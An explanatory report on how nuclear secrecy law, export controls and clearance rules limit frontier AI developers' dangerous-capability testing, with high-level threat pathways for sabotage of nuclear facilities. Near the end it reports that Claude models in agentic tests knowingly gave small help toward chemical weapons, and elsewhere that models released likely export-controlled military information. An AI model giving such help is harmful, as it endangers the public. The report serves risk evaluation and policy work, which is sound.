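# Secrecy and classification as barriers to AI developers' risk evaluation in sensitive industries

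## What must an AI developer know to test for severe misuse, and who holds that knowledge?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Before releasing a new model, they usually test whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. To make them realistic, testers need to know how attackers work, where they tend to fail and what protects the target. In nuclear security and weapons work, governments and operators keep much of that knowledge secret. Some of it is classified, which means a government restricts it by law to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. Some is unclassified but still legally protected. A private AI company may therefore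 have to assess a danger without being entitled to see the details.

### What the companies promise

Developers carry out most of this testing under safety policies that they write themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do the same at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve that had done so by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The central promise is that the company will look for certain dangerous abilities and, if it finds them, will tighten security against theft of the model and limit what users can get out of it. Nine of the twelve policies also set out conditions under which the company would stop a release.

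The policies are no longer purely voluntary. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish such a framework, comply with it, and describe how they define and assess their thresholds. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, if a model materially contributes to it.

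Companies differ in how firmly they commit themselves, and they keep revising the wording. Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic does commit to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with its threat models, evidence and safeguards. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its main policy, the Preparedness Framework. The underlying reasoning, which runs from a threat model to an evaluation and then to a threshold, has changed much less than the commitments.

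### From threat model to threshold

A threat model is an account of who might cause a harm, by which steps, and where AI could help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which frontier developers work on safety and share information, surveyed its members' practice in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts may start with a catastrophe and ask what a model could contribute to it, or start with what a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. They consult specialists, run tabletop exercises and study the history of comparable technologies. They use this work to develop threat pathways, each of which is a sequence of steps from intention to harm.

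A pathway is useful because it shows where people get stuck. Testers should focus on the step that has stopped nearly everyone, since a model's help there could matter far more than help with a step anyone can already manage.

Ideally, a tester would measure uplift, the increase in a person's chance of succeeding that comes from using the model. Uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₀ is the chance of success without the model and *p*₁ is the chance with it. If 2 in 100 attempts would succeed without the model and 5 in 100 with it, the uplift is three percentage points, and the number of successes more than doubles. No one can measure this directly for severe misuse, because that would mean letting people attempt the real thing. Developers instead use proxy tests, in which harmless or public material stands in for the dangerous task.

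Proxy results can understate or overstate the risk a model poses. OpenAI treats the ability it measures as a lower bound, because others may later get more out of the same model with better tools. It also states that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) warns that better information alone may not get a novice past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory and to dangerous materials. A model can therefore do well on questions and still add little to anyone's chance of causing harm.

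A risk threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer or government requires further safeguards. Most companies define theirs by capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), they do this because capability is currently easier to quantify than risk, although capability thresholds can miss how people would use a system after its release. Crossing a threshold does not automatically bar release, but the company must then judge whether the model is acceptable with its safeguards in place, considering how well those safeguards work and how well society could cope.

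Google links its thresholds to its threat model most explicitly. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defining "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm along those paths. Google's evaluations target the same scenarios. This is a sensible design, but a path missing from the threat model is likely to be missing from the tests and thresholds as well.

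In cybersecurity, a developer recently followed the chain to its end. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards. Software suits this sort of testing because a tester can install a copy of a program and let the model attack it, which nobody can do with a nuclear plant.

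### Sabotage of a nuclear facility

For example, an attack meant to release radiation from a nuclear facility follows a simple outline. The attacker picks a site, learns how it works and what protects it, gains access (in person, through an insider or through its computers), and damages a critical system before anyone can stop the attack.

No single party knows enough to turn that outline into a complete threat model, though each could write part of it. An analyst has to know who might attempt an attack, and intelligence agencies and police forces are best placed to say which groups have shown an interest, what they tried and what went wrong. The analyst also needs to know which systems matter and how they are protected. The operator knows this for its own site. The regulator knows it in less detail but for many sites, and in the United States it also sets the strength of attack a plant must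 be able to withstand. Weapons laboratories have less to add on sabotage. Their knowledge matters most for a related harm, the theft of nuclear material, where the analyst needs to know what a thief could make with it. The developer knows what its model can do, such as piecing together scattered facts about a site or writing convincing messages to the site's staff.

The evaluation is harder to mark than to run. A developer can easily ask a model to plan an attack on an invented plant, and knows better than anyone how to switch off the model's refusals and give it good tools for the test. But judging whether the plan would work takes someone who knows how real facilities detect and delay intruders, and such people mostly work for operators, regulators or government laboratories. A developer that marks the answers without their help may mistake fluent nonsense for a serious danger, or dismiss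 a plan that a plant's own security staff would find alarming.

The developer needs *p*₀ to set the threshold but does not know it. Google, for example, defines its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats by the additional harm expected relative to a world without generative AI. Applying this definition to sabotage requires some idea of how often attackers would succeed today. Operators and regulators have evidence from security exercises, and intelligence agencies have estimates of how many capable attackers there are. The developer knows how many people use its model and how often its safeguards fail. Secret information cannot settle how much added risk is tolerable, and the Frontier Model Forum says that question calls for public debate.

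Existing policies deal with this case only indirectly. Six of the twelve policies METR compared listed CBRN threats as a category, mostly in reference to weapons. Anthropic's current table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI set no separate threshold for sabotage of a nuclear facility, though Google's and OpenAI's cyber thresholds could cover a digital attack on one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological risk as a "research category", for which the company was still developing threat models and evaluations.

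Secrecy explains part of this, at least for weapons. OpenAI states that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". But in the same passage it also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, and it prioritizes biological tests because it considers the potential harm greater. A brief nuclear section in a company's policy is therefore weak evidence that secrecy was the obstacle, since the company may have judged other dangers more pressing.

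### Why the information is secret

Nuclear operators use "defence in depth", which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes as several independent layers of physical and digital protection, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the next. Operators apply the strictest measures to the most dangerous material. Cameras and network monitoring detect an intrusion, while barriers, locked areas and control systems with no outside connection slow it down until someone can respond.

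Operators restrict information about the layout of facilities, the schedules of transports and the configuration of security systems, which makes it harder for an attacker to choose a target and prepare an effective plan. A lorry carrying nuclear material, for example, is difficult to ambush if no outsider knows the day or the road. An attacker who doesn't know exactly where a fence or alarm is and how it works can't rehearse against it or plan a way round it, and must improvise under time pressure. Secrecy is only one layer of protection, and a well-run plant should survive the loss of some of it, but each published detail makes the plant more dependent on the other layers.

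Giving an AI company realistic test material is risky for a plant's operator, because a good set of test questions about a real plant, with correct answers, would nearly be a list of its weak points. The company would have to store that list, show it to staff and feed it to a model, and each of these creates another way for the information to leak.

The civil nuclear industry has also long been open about safety and operations, and much of the information that would interest an attacker is scattered across public documents. That openness may have carried less risk when a person had to request the documents and read them one by one. A model can collect and combine them quickly, which gives operators a new reason to publish less and developers a new reason to find out what their models can infer from what is already public.

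### What governments cannot see

A regulator, in turn, may know a plant in detail but have little idea what the newest model can do. The developer knows how it trained the model, how the model behaves without safeguards, what the tests showed, and which stronger systems it has not released.

A developer can also see how people use its models. OpenAI says it monitors its released models with automated detection, human review and investigations. Someone who spent weeks asking about the guards and control systems of one plant might appear in a company's logs well before the police noticed them. But an agency that could recognise this pattern does not have the logs, and the company may miss it because it does not know which questions would worry a security officer or which names are already on a watch list.

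Companies pass on some of this information, largely on terms they choose themselves. Google "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That information may include the model's characteristics, the design and results of evaluations, and plans for reducing the risk. The provision does not apply if Google considers the risk mitigated. OpenAI has committed to reporting incidents to the authorities where the law requires it. Anthropic publishes its risk reports but may black out passages to protect trade secrets, to comply with national security restrictions or to keep dangerous details from the public, which is much the same reason an operator hides a floor plan. It has committed to disclosing that each redaction exists and to showing the full text to at least 200 employees.

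The Frontier Model Forum argues that nuclear security experts can describe credible threats to developers without revealing the most sensitive details, and that developers can explain in return what their models can and cannot do. Even so, it regards the present restrictions as a significant barrier. It claims that without realistic and detailed information about threats and vulnerabilities, a developer will struggle to understand the pathways to harm, design effective evaluations and set meaningful thresholds. The Forum represents the developers, and it bases this view on workshops with specialists, with no comparison of tests made with and without the restricted material.

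## Which rules keep the information from AI companies?

The restrictions behind the Frontier Model Forum's complaint come from several bodies of law. Some protect a government's documents, while others cover a subject regardless of who writes about it. The second kind creates an unusual problem for a company whose product can write about almost anything. The table lists the main rules in the United States, where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are based.

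| Sector | Rule | What it covers | Who may see it | Maximum criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security in general | Executive Order 13526 (classified information) | Government information whose release could damage national security | People with a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know | 10 years; life or, in some cases, death for passing defence secrets to a foreign government |
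| Nuclear weapons and materials | Atomic Energy Act (Restricted Data) | Weapon design, manufacture and use; production of nuclear material; its use for energy, unless declassified | People with a suitable clearance and a need to know | Life with intent to injure the US; 10 years with reason to believe injury will follow |
| Civil nuclear plants | Safeguards Information | Detailed security measures at particular sites | People with a need to know who pass a background check | 2 years for a wilful breach; 20 with intent to injure the US |
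| Critical infrastructure | Protected Critical Infrastructure Information | Weaknesses that companies report voluntarily to the Department of Homeland Security | Trained officials and government contractors with a need to know | 1 year, for federal employees who disclose it |
| Banking | Confidential supervisory information | Examination reports, ratings and regulators' findings | The regulator, the bank and some of its advisers | 10 years, under a law on misuse of government property |
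| Defence and dual-use technology | Export controls (ITAR and EAR) | Technical information for making or using listed items | US citizens and permanent residents; other people if the rules or a licence allow | 20 years and $1 million |

### Information that belongs to someone else

Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, governs ordinary classified information. Officials mark a document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its release could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. It would cover an intelligence report on a group that tried to break into a reactor site, but not a developer's own guess at how such a group would proceed, even a good one, unless the developer made it for the government.

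A developer's findings could still become secret once it shared them with the government. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes that companies tell government AI safety institutes about early signs of a dangerous capability. As a capability approached an agreed red line, the institutes would protect the information more strictly, if necessary by marking it "controlled" or classifying it. The company would still know its own results, but the government could then discuss its analysis of them only with company staff who held clearances.

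Most of what a tester would want to know about the sabotage of a nuclear plant is controlled unclassified information, a group of categories that the law restricts without classifying. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civil plants, protects security plans, alarm layouts and similar details as Safeguards Information. Its rules bind anyone who produces, receives or acquires such information, so a developer that obtained a plant's security plan would also have to protect it. The category covers the actual measures at identifiable sites, so a test built around an invented plant should fall outside it, provided the plant is not modelled too closely on a real one.

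The rules on Protected Critical Infrastructure Information are easier for an AI developer to get around if the information's owner helps. Congress created the category in 2002 so that companies would tell the government about weaknesses in power grids, pipelines and other infrastructure without fear that rivals, litigants or journalists would obtain the reports. The penalties apply to federal employees who leak the reports. A utility that has submitted a report can still show its own records to an AI developer. The developer cannot get the government's collection of reports from many companies this way, and that collection would show which weaknesses recur.

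Banks have less freedom to share information because US bank regulators treat examination reports and ratings as the regulator's property, even when the bank has a copy. A bank could describe its payment systems to a developer, but it would need the regulator's consent to share an examiner's assessment of those systems' defences.

### Born secret

Nuclear weapons information has had its own secrecy law since 1946, when Congress continued the strict controls of the wartime bomb project, according to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*. The current law is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Its definition of restricted data, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. It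 excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

That definition doesn't require the data to come from the government. Lawyers therefore describe Restricted Data as "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if an undergraduate works it out alone. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, contrast it with ordinary classified information, which is open until an official classifies it.

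The legal definition of Restricted Data covers more than the government keeps secret. The Atomic Energy Act requires officials to review Restricted Data continuously and release what they safely can. Its policy section, reproduced by GovInfo, also favours spreading scientific and technical information about atomic energy. Most of the engineering of civil power reactors has been public for decades. The Restricted Data rules therefore seriously hinder testing whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon or produce material for one, but only slightly hinder testing whether it could help someone sabotage a power station.

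A court has tested the doctrine against a publisher only once. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland, who had no access to classified documents, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop publication. In *United States v. Progressive*, it argued that the danger came from combining concepts that no one had disclosed "in conjunction with one another". The judge accepted, with some apprehension, that freedom of speech did not extend that far and issued a preliminary injunction.

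The government dropped the case before a higher court could rule on it, after a newspaper published a letter with much the same information, and the magazine then printed the article. That left only a trial judge's preliminary ruling, which does not bind other courts. Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying censorship in advance. The Supreme Court has never considered whether the government may apply the born secret rule to a private citizen's own work.

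### Can a test break the law?

Language models routinely collect scattered public facts and fit them together, as Morland did by hand. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gave instructions for a nuclear weapon might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had learned everything from public sources, and they see a "high chance" of liability. In their view, if a company runs the model on its own servers and can filter its output, perhaps only the answers would be born secret. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can remove the safeguards, so the weights themselves might be Restricted Data from the moment the model learned the information.

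The definition of Restricted Data (RD) and the criminal offences are settled law. Zhang and Henderson infer that the law applies to a model's answer as it did to Morland's article, but they cite no case in which a court or the Energy Department has applied it that way. One federal regulation weakens their inference. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing whether information that private persons generate in the United States without a government contract "is classified as RD", and neither may delegate the decision. An earlier version of the rule, printed by GPO (2013), also required a public notice of each determination.

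It is unclear whether such a decision makes the information secret or only confirms that it was secret all along. If the decision makes it secret, a developer's transcripts are unrestricted until a very senior official makes a decision about them. The view that it only confirms existing secrecy fits the statute better, but the other view is closer to how the department must proceed in practice. A cautious company lawyer would have to plan for both.

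The legal risk also depends on what the tester does with the answer. Asking for it carries the least legal risk, because the offence of acquiring Restricted Data (OpenJurist's *42 USC 2275*) applies only to people who intend to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and an honest safety tester intends neither.

It is harder to tell whether a company breaks the law by keeping a model's answer. The Atomic Energy Act's main offences concern acquiring, communicating and tampering with Restricted Data, and a company that only stores a transcript does none of these. But the Espionage Act also punishes people who wilfully keep defence information they have no authority to hold. It is an open question whether that could apply to text that a model assembled from public sources.

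Passing the answer on carries the most risk. GovInfo's *Communication of Restricted Data* makes it a crime to disclose such data, to anyone, with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The version of the statute on the legal database Justia sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for this, and of ten years for someone who has only "reason to believe" the data will be used that way. A confidential report to a safety team hardly fits that description, but publishing the answer or releasing a model known to give it fits much better.

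Zhang and Henderson note that the judge in the *Progressive* case seemed to infer the publisher's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information itself. They add that a prosecutor could cite, as evidence of what AI companies knew, the companies' public warnings that their models might soon pose nuclear and other mass-casualty risks. If that is right, the law discourages thorough testing, because a company that tests and records an alarming result has more reason to believe in the danger than one that never looked.

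GovInfo's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* sets out a further offence, which does not require anyone to expect harm. Current and former contractors of US agencies, and their employees, commit it if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person and have reason to believe that it is Restricted Data. The penalty is only a fine. But several frontier developers have held federal contracts, and on its wording the provision could apply to one of their engineers who showed an unauthorised colleague a test result containing Restricted Data.

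Prosecution is unlikely. Cases over leaked Restricted Data are very rare, partly because a trial may force the government to reveal more of the secret, and prosecutors have tended to use the Espionage Act instead. The rules probably affect testing mostly through legal advice. A company that cannot rule out an offence may avoid asking its model the most revealing questions or writing down the answers. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and tell developers how to evaluate their models for this problem. Proposals for a legal safe harbour to protect good-faith testers have the same aim.

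A tester without a clearance may also have trouble recognising Restricted Data at all. Officials decide what is secret using classification guides that outsiders mostly cannot read. The tester cannot simply ask someone who knows, either. The 2013 regulations included a "no comment" policy, under which people with authorised access were not to confirm whether information already in public was classified or technically accurate. The policy is reasonable, because a series of confirmations and denials would soon reveal the secret, but it leaves the company with an answer from its model that may be worthless or may be a felony to publish.

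### Export controls on answers

Export controls cover far more information than nuclear secrecy rules do, including a good deal of ordinary engineering. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restrict technical data about military equipment. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that both apply to what a model writes, because they define controlled information by what it enables someone to do, regardless of who or what produced it.

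Both sets of rules exempt information that is already public. The article gives several reasons why this exemption doesn't settle the matter for AI developers, even though they train their models largely on public text. A model can combine published facts into guidance that appears in no publication, much as Morland did. The ITAR exemption applies only to information released through certain channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research. A reply to one user is not a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

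The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models would give out information controlled under the ITAR, working with an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department which items the ITAR covers. They asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to get round the models' safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled. The result is a proof of concept, since nobody built anything to check that the answers were correct, and the State Department made no ruling on them. The institute has not disclosed which categories it tested, to avoid helping anyone evade the controls, so developers cannot use the published result to find the gap in their own models.

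Sending such an answer to a user abroad counts as an export. According to the article, the most defensible view is that the developer is the exporter, at least when it runs the model itself, because it decides who gets access and with what safeguards. Civil liability under these rules does not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. At the time of the article, neither department had issued authoritative guidance on the question.

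The same rules apply inside the company's offices. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, staff often use an unreleased model with its refusals switched off, which makes it more likely to produce controlled information. If a foreign colleague reads the output, the test may be an unlicensed export. The article recommends a technology control plan, which universities and defence companies already use. Under such a plan, the company screens staff, restricts access and logs what people ask the model. This is workable, but someone must decide in advance which questions are off limits to each colleague, even as a reader of the answers.

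In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to the models themselves. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, then its newest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

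The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a section of the EAR. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this section concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, whereas the letter restricted foreign nationals from everywhere. The essay also doubts that using a model over the internet is an export, because users receive only replies, not the weights or source code, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department might respond that a foreign laboratory can ask a model enough questions to train a copy of it. But the same regulations do not treat sharing a finished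 program with a foreign person as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights the clearest case of controlled technology, certain dangerous answers an arguable case, and remote access the weakest case. A control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary users, because the weights stay on the company's servers, but it would restrict foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that these employees might include the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

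Companies cannot easily plan for such orders. The Commerce Department does not publish these letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so one developer cannot learn from another's letter what the government considers dangerous. The published rules offer little more guidance. The Biden administration wrote a rule placing model weights on the control list, but nobody enforced it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November.

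### Clearances and foreign staff

A developer needs clearances to see classified information lawfully. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for a facility clearance, normally because a contract requires access. Officials then examine whether foreigners own or influence the company, and its senior managers obtain personal clearances. If the company will hold classified material on its own premises, it must also set up approved rooms and computers. Each employee who will see the material goes through a background investigation. The Energy Department has its own clearances for Restricted Data, called Q and L, and Q gives access to the most sensitive weapons information.

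A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but an official must also decide that the person needs the specific information requested. Under Executive Order 13526, that need must relate to a lawful government function. A company's wish to test its own product does not obviously qualify. The case is much stronger if an agency has asked for the test or is taking part in it.

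Cleared employees also cannot use what they learn in their ordinary work. They may not type a secret into a model that runs on commercial servers, use it to grade the model's answers on an office laptop, or cite it to uncleared directors as a reason to lower a threshold. If the test depends on the secret, the model has to move to a network approved for it. Anthropic did this in 2024, when specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, examined Claude 3 Sonnet. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the company described this as probably the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

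Nationality is a particular difficulty because a substantial part of the American AI workforce is foreign. Generally, only US citizens can obtain a clearance. A foreign specialist may occasionally receive a limited authorisation for less sensitive material, but not for Restricted Data. Export controls, by contrast, treat permanent residents like citizens. A French engineer with a green card may therefore read controlled missile data at work but cannot join the team that tests the company's AI model on classified weapons information.

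The two export regimes treat nationality differently. If a researcher was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen, only Canada counts under the EAR, while both countries count under the ITAR. A developer may therefore have to choose its evaluators partly by nationality. The person who best understands how to draw out a model's hidden abilities, or who built the tools for doing so, may not be allowed to see the evaluation questions.

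Google also faces a geographical barrier because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the exchange of Restricted Data with other nations except under special agreements. Britain has had such an agreement with the United States since 1958, but it is between governments for defence purposes and gives a private laboratory no rights.

### Britain and the European Union

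British law also makes it risky for private people to handle nuclear security information. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, anyone who discloses information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site commits an offence if they intend that result or are reckless about it. The maximum sentence is seven years. The offence applies whether or not the information came from a government file, so a tester in London would have to consider it before publishing a model's plausible plan for attacking a real plant. A careful company can defend itself more easily under the recklessness standard than under the American "reason to believe" standard, because it can show what precautions it took.

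British clearances work broadly like American ones, with background checks for individuals, separate approval for company premises and access only for those who need it. Nationality matters somewhat less, because the standard checks look mainly at how long a person has lived in Britain, although departments can reserve posts for British nationals. British and EU export law has no general equivalent of the deemed export, so a company in London or Paris can usually share controlled technology with a foreign employee in the same office without a licence.

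In the European Union, different authorities hold the duty to assess the danger and the power to reveal secrets. The AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model meeting the test for "high-impact capabilities", as Pistillo and Stix describe. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm among the risks that signatories must always assess. For background on a risk, the Code points them to sources such as published literature, past incidents and interviews with experts, but it does not give them access to classified material.

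The Commission has no power to grant that access, because defence and nuclear weapons secrets belong to the member states. The EU treaties allow a state to withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. France, the only member with nuclear weapons, does not have to help an AI company find out whether its model has reproduced part of a French design.

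One way around this is to have a public body run the sensitive part of the test. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields such as aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the information was sensitive and the potential harm was great. A brief comparison of the American regimes with their British and EU counterparts found no major differences. The paper covers who carries out audits, not secrecy law, and a public auditor still needs permission from whichever agency or government holds the secret.

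## How much do secrets hide about the routes to harm?

Secrecy rules weaken a company's tests only if the protected information would change the results. The AI industry's study of nuclear security treats restricted information as a serious obstacle, and two weapons specialists partly blame a lack of intelligence information for companies' retreat from safety commitments. But in the 1960s, a secret American experiment suggested that good physicists could design a nuclear weapon from published books and papers. Many specialists think a terrorist group's main problem would be getting the fissile material.

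### What nuclear experts told the AI companies

The industry study is the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* on nuclear security, published in January 2026. It draws on workshops that the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a non-governmental institute that the Austrian foreign ministry helped to found. The center's own account, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025), describes two online meetings between AI companies and nuclear security experts, in July and October, and further consultations with both groups. In December the center and the Forum held a half-day meeting and a panel under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what they hear but not who said it.

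The participants considered only how a general-purpose model might help people carry out an attack with very severe consequences. They did not consider the danger that someone might tamper with the AI systems a plant itself uses.

The nuclear experts consistently named two outcomes as the worst. One is the theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity usable in a weapon, which requires getting into a guarded facility's stores. The other is sabotage that causes a massive release of radiation, which requires access to the systems that prevent such a release. Both require defeating a particular site's security, so a developer needs to know whether its model would make that easier.

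According to the Forum, three abilities might do so. A model could collect scattered public information about a facility and infer where it is weak. It could help someone draft and refine a plan, for example by comparing ways to get past several layers of security. It could also fabricate convincing messages or operating data to deceive staff, or help identify an employee who might become an insider. All three would be just as useful against other kinds of infrastructure.

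The Forum expects AI to speed up existing threats more than to create new ones. Lackner and Kara report that their experts generally agreed a model would help most with choosing a target and planning, since an attacker would probably still have to enter the most dangerous sites in person. Some doubted that the newest models add much even to these tasks, because older software could already sift large amounts of data.

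The study summarizes what experts said and includes no measurements. The Forum calls the discussions preliminary, doesn't report how many experts took part or how much they disagreed, and describes no test of a model. The Forum also funded the workshops, although Lackner and Kara present their findings as independent. The choice of the two worst outcomes is the best-supported part of the study, because it matches what states and operators already work hardest to prevent. The three abilities are untested hypotheses.

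The same caution applies to the Forum's complaint that restrictions on information hinder developers' threat models, evaluations and thresholds. This is plausible, but the Forum gives no example of a test that misled a developer or a threshold that was set wrongly because the developer lacked restricted information.

### A way round weapon secrets

At the start of the workshops, experts warned that progress is difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The Forum replies that the problem "can be effectively avoided" by looking at the security of materials and facilities instead of the design of weapons. Lackner and Kara make the same case. A group cannot build a bomb without nuclear material, so a developer can learn a good deal by asking whether its model would help someone steal that material, without discussing how a bomb works.

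This does avoid most of the trouble with Restricted Data, since fences and guards are not part of weapon design. But later in the same paper, the Forum identifies plant security as the subject on which restricted information holds developers back. "Avoided" is therefore too strong, because the developer now faces secrets about plant security instead of weapon design.

The exchange is still worth making because much about civil plants is public. Lackner and Kara mention regulatory applications, environmental and siting studies, and court cases. If a plant's own documents leave out a detail, those of another plant with the same design may include it. A developer can give a model this material and see what the model infers, which would not be safe with weapon designs.

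A developer cannot easily check whether a model's inferences about restricted information are correct. Lackner and Kara raise the possibility that a model might "fill in" the passages that a regulator has blacked out of a public document. Any developer can ask a model to try, but only someone with the original can tell whether it succeeded. The public record may show what there is to attack at a site, while the restricted part shows whether the guards and barriers would stop an attack.

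The Forum also describes a difficulty that has little to do with secrecy. In biology and chemistry, specialists can identify knowledge that is dangerous in itself, and a developer can try to stop its model from giving it out. This is much harder in nuclear security. For instance, how a common type of alarm works is ordinary technical information until somebody connects it to a particular site. Even with access to every plant's security plan, a developer would struggle to write a general rule about what its model should refuse to discuss.

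For this reason the Forum suggests that stress-testing the plants may be more useful than stress-testing the models. Lackner and Kara go further and conclude that the nuclear security community will have to bear most of the responsibility. They consider it unrealistic to design AI safeguards against every route to an attack, partly because facilities differ so much and keep so much secret. They add that attackers can easily remove the safeguards from models whose weights are public.

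That conclusion is reasonable, though it suits the companies whose industry body paid for the workshops. A plant's operator can give a commercial model only public documents and compare the model's guesses with what the operator knows, without revealing any secrets. But the operator would be testing a released model with its refusals switched on. An attacker who got past the refusals, or who waited a year for a better model, might get more out of the same documents.

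### Do companies test for the wrong threats?

A company that knows little about real attackers may also study the wrong harms. In the *Time* essay *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI safety work concentrates too heavily on a "lone wolf virus terrorist", meaning one person who tries to start a pandemic. Rebecca Hersman used to direct the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

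Hersman and Nelson think that companies and the institutions that advise them pay far less attention to states and organised terrorist groups, and to chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person. A test about viruses cannot replace tests for these threats, because making a chemical weapon takes entirely different technical steps. The lesser attacks could still kill many people, and someone who uses a model to explore one may be practising for something worse.

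Hersman and Nelson write that major AI companies have been retreating from their safety promises, probably in part because the companies lack classified data. They believe neither governments nor companies can see the whole threat alone.

Their description of the tests fits Anthropic fairly well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month as the essay, has a chapter on known chemical and biological weapons. The chapter describes Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, as highly knowledgeable in both fields, but all five kinds of evidence in the results table concern biology. Anthropic says it is prioritizing biological threats with pandemic potential for now. Another Anthropic framework document lists biological weapons among its priority risks, but not chemical or nuclear ones.

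Anthropic did mention chemical weapons in a separate report on sabotage by its models, released two days before the essay. In some tests in which the models operated a computer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). This was evidence of what the models were willing to do, but not of how useful their help would have been to an attacker.

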